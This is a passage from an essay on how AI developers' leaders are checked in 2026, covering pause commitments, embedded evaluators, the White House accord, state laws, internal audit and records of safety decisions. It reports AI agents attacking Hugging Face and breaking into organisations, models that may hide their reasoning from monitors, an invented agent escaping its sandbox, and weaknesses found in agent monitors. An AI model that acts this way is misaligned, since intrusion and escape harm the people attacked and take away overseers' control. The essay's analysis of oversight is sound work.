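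Amodei's November essay slightly limited how fast Anthropic could train models, which his September essay had not done. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes Amodei calling this wait "an experiment" and finds it badly inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the capabilities he fears. Waiting 14 days each time would then add at most 84 days, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislators to require would add 360 to 540 days.

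The 14-day wait does not apply to work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. A better method of understanding a model might serve both safety and capability, so an engineer could sincerely label the same project either way. An employee who disagreed with the label could cite the published commitment to wait, whereas the September essay contained no comparable commitment on speed.

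The other promises are less binding. Amodei's five principles for a law include mandatory testing and limits on self-improvement, but in November he was still asking legislators to adopt them. Six technology companies promised to police themselves in a September accord with the White House. In February, Anthropic removed its explicit commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, PC Gamer reported. Amodei now writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find that out. A promise that depends on what the leader believes is hard for colleagues to enforce, because he can always say he isn't convinced yet.

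### Did the checks hold?

Safety checks may have held against commercial pressure in 2026. If so, one would expect companies to have sometimes paused or withheld models because their own tests looked bad, even though nobody outside had complained. Alternatively, leaders may have chosen caution only once harm was public. One would then expect the stops to follow publicity, be short, and spare the products that bring in money.

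The timing mostly supports the publicity explanation. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Two employees had also warned executives about weak monitoring before the attack. OpenAI has not disclosed any pause in response to the traffic or the warnings. Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test records after OpenAI's disclosure, and only then found that Claude models had broken into real organisations.

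OpenAI's existing rules explain the slowing of Astra better than publicity does, since the company acted on a test result under a rule it had written years earlier. But it had announced 17 days before that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and staff may have read the results more cautiously than they would have in June. The decisions on Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra are harder to attribute to publicity. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview months before the attack. OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned product, because its researchers were worried about how the model behaved, although earlier incidents had also made a release riskier for the company's reputation.

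The two explanations are hard to separate because a public accident changes both the evidence and the consequences of acting on it. In the earlier illustration, a board overruled its leader when *p · H* was greater than *q · L + R*, where *p* is the chance of serious harm and *R* is the loss from disappointing people who expect a release. With *H* at 100, *q · L* at 2 and *R* at 10, the board stops a model only if *p* is above 12%. If it puts *p* at 8%, it lets the model go ahead. After an accident elsewhere, the directors might raise *p* to 13% and stop the next model because they think it more dangerous. Or they might leave *p* at 8% but find that customers now expect caution and *R* has fallen to 5. That lowers the threshold to 7%, so they would still stop the model, and an outsider would see the same pause in both cases.

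Determining whether publicity or new evidence led to the pauses would require dated records of what reviewers recommended before and after July 21, when OpenAI announced its role in the attack. If safety staff had asked for the same pauses in June and been refused, publicity was probably the reason the pauses were later approved. If they had seen no need for a pause until they learned something about their models from the attack, they were responding to evidence, as they should.

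The pauses also tested developers' resistance to commercial pressure less severely than they might have. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such commitments has strong reasons to keep training and selling models. But OpenAI's general training pauses lasted only about two weeks each, though it held some runs back longer, and it released Astra six days after restarting its large run.

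Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for its delay. Its shares were up by about 8% in early trading on November 30. Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy the shares, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from Amodei's announcement. If shareholders do reward a famous founder for caution, his standing makes a pause easier, but the pause is then weak evidence of what he would do if the share price fell by a fifth.

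Stronger evidence would be a case in which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stopped a release that management wanted, but the public record of these decisions contains none. The committee may have had few occasions to act, because its best-defined power covers releases and most of the stops in 2026 concerned training. GPT-6.1 Astra was one such occasion, and management seems to have withheld the model without a formal halt. OpenAI did not mention the committee when it explained how it had delayed Astra and judged it ready for release.

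Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". They would rather count the decisions that changed after someone challenged them than have companies aim for more stops, because a good objection can fix a plan before anyone has to block it. They would also accept an independently observed test of the power. At OpenAI, the committee could halt a minor release that Altman had approved, while outsiders checked that it stayed halted until the committee lifted the order.

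## Outside checks by evaluators, auditors and law

Outsiders can watch a test of OpenAI's safety committee only with OpenAI's permission. In September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised "embedded evaluators" the same access as employees. These evaluators don't owe their careers to the leader whose decisions they examine, but they depend on the company for access and sometimes for money, so a leader who dislikes their findings may be able to end their work. A leader can't end a law this way, but most of the new AI laws deal with disclosure and don't let anyone stop a release.

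### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

By mid-October 2026, six METR employees had placements at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

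Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted information. Anthropic seems to have moved towards these terms during the talks. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing their trade secrets.

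Other evaluators get less access than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. The highest tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after the review, so SecureBio has some reason to keep the company happy.

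METR had criticised Anthropic before getting its desks there. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of the February risk report on automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. It thought that Anthropic's survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. After this criticism, METR still tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and published reviews of two sections of the August risk report in October and November. It had also raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August, which should make it easier to stop working with a developer that sets bad terms.

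Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was in a weaker position. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will lead the embedded evaluation and that Anthropic will pay for it directly. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An Accenture manager who offends Amodei could put the partnership at risk, so she has a reason for caution that a METR researcher doesn't have.

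### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether tough tests or internal use have brought out such behaviour, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers.

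These jobs are useful, but Mowshowitz points out that none of them involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo's team might discover that a model can hide its intentions without learning whether the Safety Advisory Group had recommended against releasing it. A second Transluce project, planned for early 2027, would come closest to examining leaders' decisions, because it would cover how test results inform releases.

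According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which employees the team talks to. The agreement with Apollo lets OpenAI withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

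OpenAI says that assessors will see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and that this is only a first phase. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says the access will help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". It also says that the companies and assessors have not yet agreed on common standards for this work, which is also true at Anthropic.

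Short visits limit what even a capable evaluator can learn. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days on site and eventually had six. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

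The published terms don't give evaluators at either company the power to stop a training run or a release. Anthropic has compared its programme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the bank. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that the comparison leaves out most of what makes bank supervisors effective. A bank can't stop its supervisors' pay after a disagreement. Supervisors can also escalate a concern from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend.

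Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI developers to pay their supervisors through a shared fund run by an independent body. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board, then to that body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who doesn't report to the chief executive could halt a short list of actions, such as training above a set amount of computing power or letting agents work outside a sandbox. That would supply the authority evaluators lack today, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone used it. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023.

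### The White House accord

Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments, which the president called corporate "self-policing".

The signatories agreed to four layers of oversight:

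1. Technical controls watch models for dangerous abilities during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems they shouldn't.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

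*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, and leaves the companies to meet regularly and work out standards together. A company could therefore comply by hiring a lenient auditor and telling it to use a weak test.

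The accord's board committee matters most for a leader's power, because reviewers would report to it directly rather than through the leader's staff. But the accord doesn't change who elects the board, so at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg could still replace a committee member who opposed him. OpenAI already had a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic's board already had a safety and risk committee, so those two companies may have had little to add.

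The accord has had some visible effect. OpenAI said that its agreements with the four assessors supported its commitments under the accord, although Altman had already promised to admit evaluators 17 days before the signing. A new federal "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on October 4, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027. Its report could recommend firmer measures or confirm that the government considers promises sufficient.

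### State laws and the European code

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls it the first law in the United States to regulate developers of frontier models. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

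The law's whistleblower rules bear more directly on leaders. They protect employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not retaliate if such an employee reports a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who raised a concern monthly updates on it, and share reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person, so an accusation against a chief executive can reach the board without going through the chief executive.

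The law's protection for disclosures doesn't cover product engineers with no safety duties, or conversations with outside evaluators. After his dismissal from OpenAI in October, Mikita Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed that description and said it remained committed to working closely with independent safety organisations.

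There has been little enforcement of SB 53. In February, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). When California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, press reports said the case was based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and did not mention SB 53.

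Older laws can still apply to safety decisions. California wants the court to order better monitoring and secure test environments, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Rob Bonta, the attorney general, alleges 80 known incidents. If each counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the challenged practices. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. A court order would bind Altman however much his staff and investors admire him, but it would come long after the decisions it corrected.

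New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The company pays these fines, so a chief executive who rushes a release risks the shareholders' money more than his own. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. Auditors could check whether a company followed its safety rules, including whether the right people approved a release, but nobody will know how thorough the audits are until the first ones are done.

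The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code's eighth commitment requires signatories to decide and document who assesses whether they handle severe risks adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

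A company that sells its models in Europe must comply with the EU's AI Act. The code of practice is voluntary and gives a company one way to show that it complies. The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

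| Check | Conditions of a working review it supplies | Does it bind? | Can the leader withdraw it? | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Information and willingness to object | Only by agreement | Probably, at a cost to his reputation | Yes, METR has published critical reviews |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Some information | Only by agreement | Yes, by not renewing | Agreements signed in November 2026 |
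| White House accord | Information for a board committee | No | Yes | OpenAI cites it as a reason for admitting assessors |
| California's SB 53 | Protection for objectors, information for directors | Yes, since January 2026 | No | One public complaint, which OpenAI disputes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Information for the state | From January 2027 | No | Not yet in force |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Information from audits | Audits from 2028 | No | No audits yet |
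| EU code of practice | Information for the board | On signatories, with the AI Act behind it | He can leave the code but not the Act | Enforcement began only in August 2026 |
| California's lawsuit | Authority that lasts, if the state wins | If the court orders it | No | Pending |
| Attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI | Authority for a committee to halt a release | Yes | Not alone | No known halt |

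The checks that a leader can't withdraw mostly produce documents, and the people best placed to interpret those documents are involved because the company invited them. Some of these checks could strengthen one another. For example, an evaluator has no authority to act on an alarming finding, but publishing it could inform OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has that authority and may not otherwise know about the problem.

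### Internal audit that reports to the board

The leader's own board can commission a more detailed review than most outsiders can conduct. Listed companies and banks commonly have internal auditors, who check whether the organisation's controls work and report directly to the board. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model is dangerous, while an internal auditor would check whether the group received all the test results, whether anyone rushed it, and what happened to its advice.

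Gomez and colleagues describe how this could work at an AI developer. A chief audit executive would identify the main risks and propose a plan for the board to approve. Auditors could then examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or how the company makes decisions. Audits of models give the most direct evidence about danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release, and go out of date as people find new ways to misuse a model. Audits of decision-making are cheaper, interfere less with launches, and stay valid longer because committees and approval rules change more slowly than models.

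An audit of past safety decisions would be the most useful check against shielding founders from scrutiny. Suppose an auditor reviews 40 safety decisions from one year, ten of them proposed by founders. If reviewers waived a required test for six of the founders' proposals and six of the other 30, the waiver rates are 60% and 20%. The founders' proposals may have been safer, so the auditor would next compare decisions that carried similar risks. The audit would give the board evidence about how its own company treats prominent people, which studies of journal referees can't provide.

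Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, so a company audited once a year would release about three models between audits. They suggest combining scheduled audits with rapid reviews or continuous checks. They also favour having an employee lead the work and bring in outside specialists, because the employee can see sensitive material that the company wouldn't show a contractor, and the specialists are less dependent on its managers. Auditors could read the most sensitive files in a locked-down "clean room" or have access only for a limited time.

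An internal auditor can be no more independent than the company's board. Gomez and colleagues cite Jonas Schuett, an early advocate of internal audit at AI developers, who doubted that an audit team could easily stay independent in a fast-moving, founder-led company. Directors at OpenAI or Anthropic are freer than Meta's to act on a critical report, although some may be unwilling.

### A record of who decided and who objected

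An auditor can't reconstruct a decision that people made in an unrecorded conversation. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers write a record of each important safety decision before they act on it. The record would include who supplied the evidence, who challenged the plan and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still stop or undo the decision. The company would later add what happened. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in the idea.

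The details are meant to protect the person who objects. Her pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going through. A supervisor reads the whole record, but the public sees only a summary, which leaves out her name and identifies anyone who overrides a warning. The record covers the release and earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor, because those choices can make a release hard to refuse.

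In an invented example, a developer plans to release a coding agent called Heron on March 1. The founder, who is also the chief executive, has announced the date on stage.

| Entry | Full record | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The head of security reports that Heron left its test environment in 3 of 200 runs. Staff have finished 60 of 100 planned tests on long tasks. | Tests found a containment problem, and some tests were unfinished. |
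| Challenge | On February 18, a safety engineer asks for a two-week delay to finish the tests, and for internet access to be off by default. | One reviewer objected before the decision. |
| Decision | On February 22, the founder agrees to turn internet access off but refuses the delay. He writes that Heron escaped only when it had internet access. | The founder, by name, accepted one request and overrode another. |
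| Way back | The company can shut Heron down within an hour, but can't undo changes it has made to customers' systems. | The company can withdraw Heron but not reverse all its effects. |
| What happened | On March 15, staff finish the tests and find that Heron can also escape without internet access. The company withdraws it for repairs. | The company withdrew Heron after 14 days. |

Without the record, colleagues might remember only that safety staff had looked at Heron and that the founder had made it safer. The record preserves the claim on which he based his refusal, which later tests showed was wrong. The error doesn't make his decision unreasonable. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the decision by what he knew on February 22 and by whether he answered the warning in writing, which he did. A reviewer might still ask why he didn't wait for the tests that could have checked his claim.

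A board that kept such records could also estimate *f*, the rate of false assurances in the earlier calculation. If ten models turned out to have serious faults and the founder had vouched for eight of them, the best estimate of *f* would be 80%, regardless of his press coverage.

The record informs reviewers and preserves the objection after the meeting, but the safety engineer still has no authority to stop Heron. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add a rule, published in advance, about what a company must finish before taking the next step. They would also publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If the rule had required all planned tests to be finished before release, the founder would have had to break a public commitment on February 22, not just refuse a colleague's request.

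### Objections to letting outsiders in

Outside checks take money and staff time. A small developer may struggle to pay for audits that a large one can afford, and that would give an advantage to the companies whose leaders are already the most powerful. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest scaling rules to a model's capabilities and letting small companies share supervisors. Starting with audits of decision-making would also keep the cost down, since such audits need fewer rare specialists.

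Giving more people access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Limited access and clean rooms reduce the risk but can't remove it, because the secrets a company most wants to protect may be the ones an evaluator needs. Anthropic's compromise with METR addresses part of that problem by letting the company hide a detail while allowing readers to find out if METR disagrees.

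Evaluators may also be lenient toward a company they depend on. The auditing firm Arthur Andersen earned millions from Enron and approved its accounts before both collapsed. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire is said to have turned it down. Paying evaluators from a shared fund would make them less financially dependent on the companies they assess, and a waiting period before they can take jobs at those companies would reduce another incentive to be lenient.

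Neither remedy would stop an evaluator from going easy on a leader out of admiration, as Vernon Smith's referees may have done. Evaluators can't avoid knowing whose company they are assessing, but they could, like internal reviewers, write down their findings before meeting the chief executive.

Outsiders also know less than the people they check. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents, and thinks the number of evaluators should grow with the models' capabilities. Six people will probably miss a great deal, but they can be useful without repeating all the company's work. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems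 Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company.
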